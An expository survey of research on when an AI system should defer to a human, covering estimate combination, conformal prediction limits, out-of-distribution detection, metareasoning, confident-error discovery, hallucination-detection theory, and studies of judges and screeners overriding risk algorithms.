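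Over several cases, the average of the system's and the human's estimates can still beat both parties, because the better party may change from case to case. Suppose the right answer is yes in two cases, and the system gives yes a probability of 90% and then 50%, while the human gives 50% and then 90%. The average is 70% both times, and its squared errors add up to 0.18, compared with 0.26 for each party.

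A probability that combines the human's and the system's estimates can beat both in a single case only if it lies outside the range between them. If yes and no are equally likely at the outset, and the human and the system each put the probability of yes at 80% from independent evidence, the combined probability should be 94%. If both based their estimates on the same test result, it should stay at 80%.

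Amin and colleagues study a person who always treats the system's evidence as independent of their own. When the evidence overlaps little, even a weak system helps this person. With moderate overlap, a weak system makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. When the overlap is high, it is always better for either the person or the system to decide alone. At every level of overlap, if the system keeps improving and the person keeps making this mistake, the system eventually does better without the person.

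Even someone who combines evidence perfectly may be unsure how good the system is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person is guaranteed to benefit from the system. For instance, a scientist can easily collect a language model's forecasts for hundreds of experiments and compare them with their own, but has to run the experiments to find out how accurate the forecasts are.

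In the main model, the human and the system each estimate a number, with normally distributed errors. A cautious rule starts from the human's estimate and adds a small fraction of the part of the system's estimate that can't be predicted from the human's. This rule is certain to improve on the human's estimates on average if the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and the system's estimates are related to the truth by at least a known minimum amount.

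If the errors are positively correlated, the condition is stricter. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the system's estimate and the truth that the person considers possible, where covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. Let γ be the largest possible covariance between the two parties' errors, and v the share of the variance in the human's estimates that is due to error. A guaranteed improvement exists only if:

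γ < δ × v

If δ is 0.4, γ must be below 0.2 to guarantee a benefit when half the variance in the human's estimates is error, and below 0.04 when only a tenth is. The more accurate the human, the less error the two can share if a benefit is to be guaranteed. Byun and Wilder compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Prompts that told the models to look for factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Joint records are valuable here too, because a person who knew exactly how both sets of estimates relate to the truth could use any new information in the system's estimates.

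Campagner and colleagues derive a condition that applies to finished cases, assuming the final decision keeps the shared answer whenever human and machine agree. The final decisions are more accurate than the machine's if the human is right in more than half of the disagreements where the final decision follows the human. They are more accurate than the human's if the machine is right in more than half of the disagreements where the final decision follows the machine.

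In seven sets of decisions, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a real or simulated machine's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the machine's. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, both before and after they saw its answer. For example, radiologists reading knee scans kept their own answer against the machine's 440 times and were right 202 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% initially and 80% for the machine.

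Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. But in their own counts, the clinicians in all four sets kept their own answer in more than two thirds of disagreements, and most of the time they were wrong to do so. They seem to have overruled the machine often enough, but without knowing when they should.

Even the best rule for combining a human's answer with a model's probability can give a misleading probability for a particular case. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that this rule is not calibrated with respect to what the human sees. In the example of the telling fact, with two possible answers and the same assumption of independence as before, an answer on which human and system agree is right 96% of the time. But it is right every time if the human has noticed the fact, and 89%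 of the time if not. The 96% figure is correct on average but wrong for both of these groups, which the human can tell apart. Calibrating the model on everything both parties see would solve the problem, but the human's answer would then add little.

### Guarantees for one exact case

Without further assumptions, even a system that works alone can't get a useful guarantee of how reliable it is in a single case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a doctor who tells a patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

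The average guarantee is easy to obtain. Split conformal prediction fits a model to part of the data, measures its errors on the rest and makes the ranges wide enough to cover 95% of those errors. If the errors are measured on 99 patients, the 95th smallest sets the width. The guarantee holds for any model and any population, as long as new patients come from the same population as the old ones.

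Each patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that no method can provide this for every possible population unless the ranges it predicts are infinitely long on average. The proofs apply when inputs vary continuously, so the same exact combination of age, symptoms and test results practically never occurs twice. Without an earlier patient at exactly that point, the data can't rule out an abrupt change in the outcome there.

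Barber and colleagues then relax the requirement, so that the ranges must be right 95% of the time only in subgroups, however defined, that contain at least 10% of patients. An overall accuracy of 99.5% would achieve this, because even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution. If errors follow a bell curve, the ranges must be about 43% wider than ranges that are right 95% of the time overall. For subgroups as small as 1% of patients, they must be about 78% wider, and the increase can be much larger if extreme errors are more common than under a bell curve.

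These results concern ranges for a numerical outcome, but *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites several proofs that useful guarantees about the average outcome at an exact input are also impossible. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a system's chance of being right is an average of this kind, and the human advantage is the difference between the human's average and the system's.

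All these proofs allow the chances to differ arbitrarily between similar cases. If similar cases have similar chances, estimates for an exact case become accurate as the data grow. That assumption is often reasonable, but two patients' records may differ only in one drug allergy that changes the right treatment.

Guarantees for groups are still possible if someone limits the groups in advance. A hospital can divide its patients by age and sex and calibrate the ranges separately in each group. Barber and colleagues also give a method for overlapping groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. The method gives useful ranges when there is a lot of data relative to the complexity of the collection of groups. For groups based on distance, that complexity grows with the number of measurements per patient. A hospital deciding which cases to hand over can therefore compare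 the system with its doctors in groups it has chosen beforehand, but can't extend the result to every subgroup that someone might define later.

Another kind of guarantee depends on whether the human was right. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the human proposes a set of possible answers, such as three diagnoses, and the system then removes some and adds others. With high probability, the system must keep the right answer if the human listed it and add it if the human did not. The smallest sets that meet these requirements use two thresholds, one for the answers the human listed and one for the rest. In tests across several fields, these sets were better than those the human or the system produced alone.

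The system doesn't have to determine whether the human was right in a particular case, because the guarantees are averages over the cases in which the human was right and the cases in which the human was wrong. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the approach to repeated exchanges. In these, the human's later proposals depend on what the system did earlier, so calibration on a fixed set of past cases no longer works.

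### Detecting unfamiliar cases

The guarantees above hold on average, and they assume that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. A system could hand over cases from a different population if it could detect them. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can learn to detect such cases in general.

In their setting, a method trains only on familiar cases and is then applied to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if the method's error approaches that of the best available detector as the training data grow, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar cases look like within some permitted range. If that range is unrestricted, detection is not learnable, because the two kinds of case may overlap and the training data contain no information about where the unfamiliar ones lie or how common they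 are.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the work, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show that even without overlap, detection is learnable for standard fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also identify favourable conditions, such as unfamiliar images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that no single detector will work everywhere.

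Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a more lenient definition of learnability, in which the number of training examples required may depend on the distribution of familiar cases. Detection is still impossible if all one knows is that familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap. After any finite number of examples, an input that matches none of them could be unfamiliar or could be a familiar kind that has not yet appeared.

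Detection becomes possible if familiar and unfamiliar cases are always more than a known distance apart. The system can then flag any new case that lies farther than that from every training example. This catches every unfamiliar case, and false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results when the two kinds don't overlap and the probability of either kind changes smoothly across inputs. They suggest that practical detectors may perform well on benchmarks because real data often have such properties. But a system can't use its training data to confirm the required distance, because the data include no unfamiliar cases.

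## Reasoning about one's own reasoning

A system that can't tell whether a case is unfamiliar may still be able to tell that its reasoning about the case is going badly. It could solve the problem twice and compare the answers, or estimate whether more work would change its answer. This second-level reasoning, or metareasoning, is about whether to trust a line of reasoning, continue it or ask for help. Liu and colleagues divide it into monitoring, which assesses the reasoning, and control, which uses the assessment to decide what to do next.

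Noticing a possible error doesn't guarantee responding to it well. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) cites evidence that people who face this puzzle are aware that they might be wrong. To use that doubt, they would need a rule for when it justifies more effort.

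### The value of further thought

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a rule of this kind around 1990, notably in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treat each step of reasoning as an action that takes time and is useful only if it improves the final decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition of a step's value as the expected improvement in the decision from taking that step and continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the steps involved. The system should stop reasoning and act when no step has a positive value. Asking a human a question fits the same definition, since it also takes time and may improve the decision.

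Suppose a program has to decide whether a payment is genuine or fraudulent, and currently gives "genuine" a probability of 70%. Running a further analysis counts as 0.02 errors. There is a 60% chance that it would raise the probability to 90%, and a 40% chance that it would lower it to 40%, which would make "fraudulent" the better answer. A human reviewer would be right 85% of the time, whatever the result of the analysis, and using one counts as 0.10 errors.

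| Plan | Chance of being right | Expected cost | Chance minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Hand over now | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Analyse, then answer | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Analyse, then hand over if the probability falls | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.82 |

The best plan is to analyse first and ask the human only if the result is bad. The value of the analysis is therefore 0.12, twice what it would be if the program had to answer alone. The analysis has value only because its result might change what the program does. If no human were available and the analysis could only move the probability to 80% or 55%, the program would answer "genuine" either way, and the analysis would have no value.

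Working through every possible sequence of steps takes a lot of computation, so Russell and Wefald also used a shortcut that assumes at most one more step. The shortcut can go wrong when two steps work well together. If the analysis took 0.04 off the score, the shortcut would value it at 0.04 and handing over at 0.05, so the program would hand over the payment immediately and score 0.75, whereas analysing first would still score 0.80. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that whenever the shortcut recommends more reasoning, the full rule does too, so the shortcut can stop too early but never too late.

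They also prove that, under the full rule, the average number of steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. If the program worked alone, perfect information would add 0.30, so at 0.02 per step it should take no more than 15 steps on average. A single case may have no fixed limit, because new results can keep cancelling out earlier ones.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the estimates used in it. Suppose the program gives "genuine" a probability of 97% for a type of payment on which it is right half the time. It then calculates the value of handing over the case as −0.22, when the true value is +0.25, so it keeps the case. It also has little reason to analyse the payment further.

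### The regress

An obvious response is to check the estimates as well, but the check could also be wrong. Thorstad describes a general version of this problem, using the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person can choose an amount, but can also choose a method for deciding on the amount, or a way of selecting the method, and so on. For a system deciding whether to trust its own answer, the argument goes as follows:

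1. The system's answers are sometimes wrong.
2. The system should not rely on anything that is sometimes wrong without checking it.
3. Checking is also reasoning, and it is also sometimes wrong.
4. So the system has to check its check, then check that, and it can never act.

The second premise is the weak one. A check is worthwhile if it improves decisions enough to justify the time and computation it uses, and the possibility of error doesn't show that it will. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, add that choosing the best computations for each decision is often harder than the original problem. Simple rules can still help, such as a limit on how many moves ahead a chess program looks. They propose optimising the program as a whole. A designer looks for the program that would perform best on the expected tasks with the available hardware, and that program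 then runs its fixed checks without calculating each time whether they are worthwhile.

Thorstad discusses other replies that follow the series of decisions to infinity and look for a limit, but objects that people with limited time don't face problems of this kind. Thorstad also notes that each new level takes much more work to solve, while its benefits soon shrink.

A fixed check can help even if it is less accurate than the system it checks. For example, a system might get 920 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, while a checker that solves the same cases gets 900 right. When they disagree, the case goes to a human, who is right 85% of the time on every kind of case. The accuracy of the whole arrangement depends on how many errors the system and the checker share.

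| Errors shared | Cases handed over | System wrong in these | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (independent errors) | 164 | 72 | 967 |
| 40 | 100 | 40 | 945 |
| 80 (all of the system's errors) | 20 | 0 | 917 |

If the checker's errors are independent of the system's, it finds 72 of the system's 80 mistakes. If it makes all 80 of the same mistakes, it disagrees only when the system is right, and handing those cases to a human does harm. Handing over disagreements breaks even at about 76 shared mistakes, not counting the human's time. So a checker can still be useful when it has many of the system's weaknesses, though it misses the errors they share.

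A third solver would make things worse in this example. Suppose it is also right 90% of the time, its errors are independent of the others', and it checks the 836 cases on which the system and the checker agreed when their errors were independent. It flags 90 of them for the human, who would get about 76 right, but the system was already right on 83. The total falls from 967 to 961. The regress stops here because another check would lose more correct answers than it gained, even though eight of the 836 answers are wrong.

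Language models that review their own work may be closer to the bottom row of the table. Liu and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models reinforced their errors by reflecting on them.

### Confident errors

An "unknown unknown" is an error that a system makes with high confidence, while a "known unknown" is one it makes with low confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an image classifier trained on pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the classifier may learn to rely on it and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. A checker trained on the same pictures could easily make the same mistake.

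Ordinary confidence thresholds hide the errors a model makes confidently. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains that a person verifies a photo only when the model is uncertain about it. An organisation can check a random sample of confident answers, but this finds errors slowly when few of the answers are wrong.

Paying people to look for the errors is another option. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, tested this on two web-page classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They estimated that fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone checking pages at random would have to inspect about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it had labelled harmless.

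Workers on a crowdsourcing site submitted pages that they expected the classifier to get wrong, and earned up to 50 cents for each error. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence. Early versions of the task failed, partly because workers found it easier to submit harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged. The researchers then set separate tasks for wrongly flagged pages and for harmful pages that the classifier had missed.

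In the final version, 27% of the submissions to the hate speech classifier exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had labelled the page harmless with 100% confidence. The errors also seemed to form coherent groups.

The comparison probably exaggerates how efficient the workers were. They could see the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, so the rates leave out the pages they tried and discarded. The experiment shows that people can find confident errors when they have a reason to look, but not how many such errors remain.

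Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search. Their method groups cases with similar features and confidence levels, and a human gives the right answer for a few cases from each group. The method then takes more cases from the groups in which it has found errors, while still sampling the others. In a test with cat and dog pictures, it sampled often from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and less often from white cats. It found confident errors more efficiently than random sampling or methods that chose the least confident cases or those least like the training data.

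The method assumes that the errors cluster and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that without such features, no method would do better than a blind search. Similarly, no rule can find cases that depend on information missing from its inputs. When the method finds a cluster, the system can hand similar cases to a human. But in these experiments the human's answer counted as the truth, so they don't show whether a human would be more accurate on those cases in practice.

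### Learning to detect false statements

Searches like these supply examples of errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that a detector of hallucinations, meaning false statements produced by a language model, often needs such examples. In their setting, the detector has a list of candidate sets of statements, one of which contains exactly the true ones. It sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce a given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always correctly reports whether the model ever produces a false statement.

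To see how this can fail, suppose statements are numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. Either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown number are, and the model produces all of them. An adversary chooses the order of the examples and repeats statement 1 until the detector reports that the model makes errors. The detector must eventually report this, because statement 1 might be the only true one. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector reports errors again, then does the same with statement 3 and each later statement. The examples therefore include every statement, so all of them are true and the model makes no errors. Yet the detector reports errors infinitely often, so it never settles on the right answer.

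The general theorem is that detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when a learner could work out the whole set of true statements from such examples. Earlier work showed that learners can do this for relatively few collections of candidate sets. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly cite the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on as a collection for which detection is impossible. It is possible because the smallest number in the correct set must eventually appear among the examples, and that number identifies the set. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

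If the examples include false statements labelled as false, detection is always possible. The detector checks whether the model would produce any of them, and reports errors as soon as it finds one. If the model makes errors, one of them eventually appears in the list, and the detector never reports errors for a model that makes none.

This guarantee requires someone to label every possible statement sooner or later. Because it sets no limit on how long detection takes, a verdict of "no errors" is always provisional. The theorem covers a model that produces statements without prompts, and it concerns the model as a whole, so a system can't use it to decide whether to leave a particular answer to a human. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens when some labels are wrong, as they would be if the labellers shared the model's misconceptions.

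### Updating the estimate during the work

A system with records of its successes and failures can also learn to recognise signs of failure while it is still working. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) analyses a small language model that estimates its chance of success after each step and can pass the task to a larger model. The estimate starts at the model's usual success rate and changes with signals such as its uncertainty about the next word. In Shaikh's simulation, where the usual rate is 60%, a signal at the average level for successful attempts multiplies the odds of success by four, which raises the estimate to 86%. A signal at the average level for failures divides the odds by four, which lowers the estimate to 27%.

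Using s, h and c as before, with the larger model in place of the human, let k be the cost of each step, also measured in errors, and n the number of steps left. If the only choices are to pass on the task now or finish it alone, the small model should pass it on when:

h − s > c − nk

This is the full rule for handing over, with a discount for the work that the small model would no longer have to do. But it ignores the option of waiting for more evidence, the same fault that Hay and colleagues found in the one-step shortcut. In the simulation, h was 0.90, c was 0.15 and k was 0.002, with 40 steps. The rule handed over 62% of tasks after the first step, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. A policy that allowed for waiting handed over only 40% of tasks in total and got 96.0% right at a lower cost.

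Shaikh then changed some of the failed attempts so that their signals looked like those of successful ones. Changing 30% of the failures lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed just as much help. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better rule for when to hand over a task.

A small test with real models gave more modest results. Shaikh used two versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder on 257 programming tasks. Alone, the smaller solved 62% and the larger 81%. At the start of an answer, the small model's estimates of its own success separated its successes from its failures no better than chance (an AUC of 0.51), but by the end the AUC was 0.76. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the small model handed 37% of the tasks to the larger one, on average less than a third of the way through its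 answer, and the pair solved 75%.

The two models together generated about as much text as the small model would have alone, because the small model abandoned many failing attempts early. However, the larger model needs more computing power to produce text. The test was a single run with one pair of models, and the helper was another model, so it is weak evidence about when to ask a human.

### Outside checks

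Shaikh could tell which programs had failed by running them against a set of tests. The tests compare each program's output with the expected results, so the verdict doesn't depend on how confident the model was. A proof checker similarly applies fixed rules to each step of a formal proof. These checks can end the regress because they don't repeat the reasoning that produced the answer, and engineers can establish their reliability once for many cases.

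Tests and proofs settle only a narrow question. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests leave out, and a valid proof may prove a different statement from the one intended. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can affect both. Many decisions have no such check. Attenberg and colleagues point out that a firm that mistakes a hateful page for a harmless one may never find out.

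When a correct test fails, the system knows that its current answer is wrong, so s is zero for that answer. If it has no better answer to try, the rule for handing over becomes h > c. The test provides no information about h, so the system still has to estimate it from the helper's record on similar tasks. That record should cover tasks that the system failed, because they are often harder for the helper too. In Shaikh's experiment, the larger model solved 81% of all the tasks but only 54 (56%) of the 97 that the smaller one had failed. If c were 0.7 errors, using the 81% figure would wrongly favour handing over after a failed test, when the relevant figure is 56%.

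## Records of decisions by experts and algorithms

A system that estimates h usually has to rely on records of what people did in similar cases. Psychologists compared such records with the predictions of formulas long before anyone built a system that could hand over a case to a human. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades or the behaviour of prisoners on parole. The formulas were usually at least as accurate as the experts, although most of them did little more than add up a few facts about each person.

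The formulas often depended on human observation. In one study of patients who had shock therapy, some of the formula's inputs were the sort of vague impressions that psychiatric staff form in their everyday work. Staff also judged at a meeting how well the therapy had worked, which probably made their own predictions look more accurate than they were. The formula was still clearly more accurate. Studies like this compare two ways of combining information, and a person who combines it badly may still notice things that nobody has written down.

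Later reviews came to similar conclusions. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were substantially more accurate in only 6–16% of the studies, depending on the analysis, but in many others the two did about equally well. In another review, of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, formulas had a 13% advantage in the most rigorous comparisons. These figures are averages over whole classes of cases, so they don't show how often the expert had the better answer in individual cases.

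### The broken leg

In Meehl's best-known example, a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula has no input for broken legs, which are so rare that the data behind it may not contain any. People don't need data on cinema visits to know that a broken leg will probably keep the professor at home.

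Meehl's book also quotes an objection by the psychologist Gordon Allport. Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. The objection matters in practice when someone knows a fact that sets the delinquent apart from the rest of the class, as the broken leg does for the professor. Without such a fact, 80% may still be the best estimate.

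People too often think they have found an exception to a formula. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed the research in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula make more wrong corrections than right ones.

Overruling a formula's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of the changes are right, which is hard to achieve when the formula is already right 80% of the time. Suppose such a formula makes 1,000 predictions, and ten of them are wrong because of a "broken leg", a rare fact that the formula doesn't take into account. An expert spots all ten but also overrules 90 other predictions, of which 72 were right and 18 were wrong. The expert fixes 28 errors and creates 72, so the number of right answers falls from 800 to 756. If the expert had overruled only the ten, it would have risen to 810.

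A system can't identify the ten cases from its own inputs because those inputs don't include side information such as the broken leg. But someone could study past human overrides to learn when they tend to be right.

### Missing outcomes

Much of the evidence on this comes from bail decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City cases and compared its choices with those of judges. In one simulation, following the algorithm would have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

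These are simulations because the records are incomplete. A defendant in jail cannot fail to appear in court or commit a new crime, so the records contain these outcomes only for the people whom judges released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 60 get into trouble. An algorithm would also release 60, made up of 40 whom the judge released and 20 whom the judge jailed. Six of the 40 got into trouble, but we don't know how many of the 20 would have, so the algorithm's total could be anywhere from 6 to 26. The judge's total of 12 is within that range, so we can't tell from the records which of them chose better.

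Because the outcomes are missing, the records also do not show whether side information was useful. A judge may have jailed someone because of a threat that was not in the file, and nobody will learn whether the fear was justified. Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same file does not solve the problem, because it presupposes that the judge had no useful information beyond the file, which is the point in dispute.

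Lenient judges offer a partial solution if courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose two judges each see similar groups of 1,000 defendants, and one releases 900 while the other releases 800. Researchers can have the algorithm choose 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail, then compare the remaining 800 with the 800 the strict judge released. The outcomes are known for both groups because everyone in them was released. The method cannot show whether the lenient judge was right to jail the first 100, since their outcomes are still missing.

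### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges who had not seen its predictions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. These judges worked in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where the court used one version of a risk tool from 2016 to early 2020. The tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, which together determine the recommendation.

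The judges also received information the tool did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges. In about 10% of cases, a court officer had noted an additional risk factor, usually a perceived threat to the community.

A judge may overrule a tool's recommendations because they want to release more people than it recommends, or because they disagree with it about which defendants are dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they compared the judge's misconduct rate with that of the 70% who had the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however lenient the judge is.

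The researchers estimated the missing outcomes from differences between judges, which was possible because the court assigned cases almost at random. For example, suppose that among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending this trend gives an estimate of about 16% if all were released. The researchers repeated this for many score cut-offs. The estimates depend on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges, but several ways of extending it gave similar results.

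Without random assignment, the records would have been almost useless for this purpose. The share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released.

An estimated 90% of the judges did no better than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Overall, the judges' discretion increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates.

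For a system that has to decide when to hand over a case, the most important finding may be that the two groups of judges looked similar. They overruled the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar files. They also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. So a system would learn little from the case file about whether an override is likely to be right, and much more from the judge's own record.

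A court could give discretion only to judges with good records. This might work less well than the figures suggest, because some of those judges will have done well partly by luck. The estimate of the share of good judges allows for sampling error, but it is harder to tell whether a particular judge is good.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the first algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from the information available to the first. The better judges outperformed the algorithm's imitation of them, which suggests that whatever else they considered was useful. The other judges did worse than their imitations, so the extra information seems to have made their decisions less accurate.

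Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the risk factors noted by court officers. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges jailed more low-risk defendants, though the earlier case was almost no evidence about the later ones. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, and mental health, drug use and money as less important. These explanations are more tentative than the main result, because nobody assigned the judges different information at random.

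Other override records are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies. In one, by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. In the other, Abaluck and colleagues found that doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat were mostly not justified by differences in how well the treatment worked for different patients. Finkelstein and colleagues, however, found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Expertise is one possible reason, but the finding alone doesn't show that their choices were better.

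How often people overrule an algorithm also depends on the consequences they face for doing so. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. The results fit the idea that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who follows a lenient recommendation may face less blame if the released defendant commits a crime.

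Elections can also affect whether judges follow algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. A record of overrides therefore reflects the pressures on people as well as their knowledge. A system trained on decisions from an election year could learn a pattern that disappears soon after the vote.

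### Faulty scores in child welfare

A software fault let researchers study whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. To help them, a tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so the score screeners saw sometimes differed from the one the tool should have produced.

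Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and reported the results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and could look up information about the family, which may have made a badly wrong score look implausible.

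This design avoids part of the problem of missing outcomes, because the researchers could tell that the software had displayed the wrong score without knowing what happened to each child. But the correct score was still only an estimate of risk, so the study shows only that people could partly compensate for a broken tool. To learn whether they could improve on a working one, the county would also need outcomes for the families it did not investigate, and some abuse in those families may never come to light.

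The result is still relevant to handing over cases, because a system with corrupted inputs may produce a confident score with no sign of a fault in its calculation. The screeners could check the score against a separate source of information, the phone call. Tests give a programmer much the same advantage, although a phone call is a less reliable check.

### Cases that no algorithm can tell apart

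Override records show whether people helped on average, or whether a particular person did. Alur and colleagues developed a method to look for groups of cases in which experts can help. It first finds cases that none of the algorithms under consideration can distinguish, then checks whether experts can.

Let X be the inputs for a case, Y the outcome, scaled from 0 to 1, and F a class of algorithms that an organisation could realistically use. A group of cases S is indistinguishable to the class, with tolerance α, if every algorithm f in F satisfies:

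|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Cov is the covariance between the algorithm's predictions and the outcomes inside the group. If α is zero, a patient whom an algorithm rates as high-risk is no more likely to be ill than another patient in the same group. The algorithms may still be useful for deciding which group a patient belongs to. For example, they might correctly put one patient in a group where 80% are ill and another in a group where 10% are, without distinguishing the ill patients from the healthy ones within either group.

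Now let Ŷ be the expert's prediction, also between 0 and 1. Suppose every case belongs to exactly one such group, a division known as a multicalibrated partition. Within each group, one can fit a straight line, γ + βŶ, that predicts the outcome from the expert's answer alone. The theorem says that for every algorithm f in the class and every group, with all averages taken inside the group:

E[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

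E stands for an average, so the first term is the line's average squared error, and the first term on the right is the algorithm's. Adjusting the expert's answers in this simple way gives a lower squared error than any algorithm in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's answers and the outcomes, minus a small allowance for α.

The proof starts from the squared error of predicting the group's average outcome for every case, which equals the variance of Y. No algorithm in the class can reduce this error by more than 2α, because none of them varies enough with the outcome. The line based on the expert's answers reduces it by the squared covariance of those answers with Y, divided by the variance of the answers. Because the answers lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance.

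For example, suppose half the patients in a group are ill and α is zero. The best any algorithm in the class can do is give everyone a 50% risk, which has a squared error of 0.25. If a doctor is right about 80% of the ill patients and 80% of the healthy ones, the doctor's judgements have a covariance of 0.15 with the outcome. Four times the square of that covariance is 0.09, so the error falls by that amount, to 0.16.

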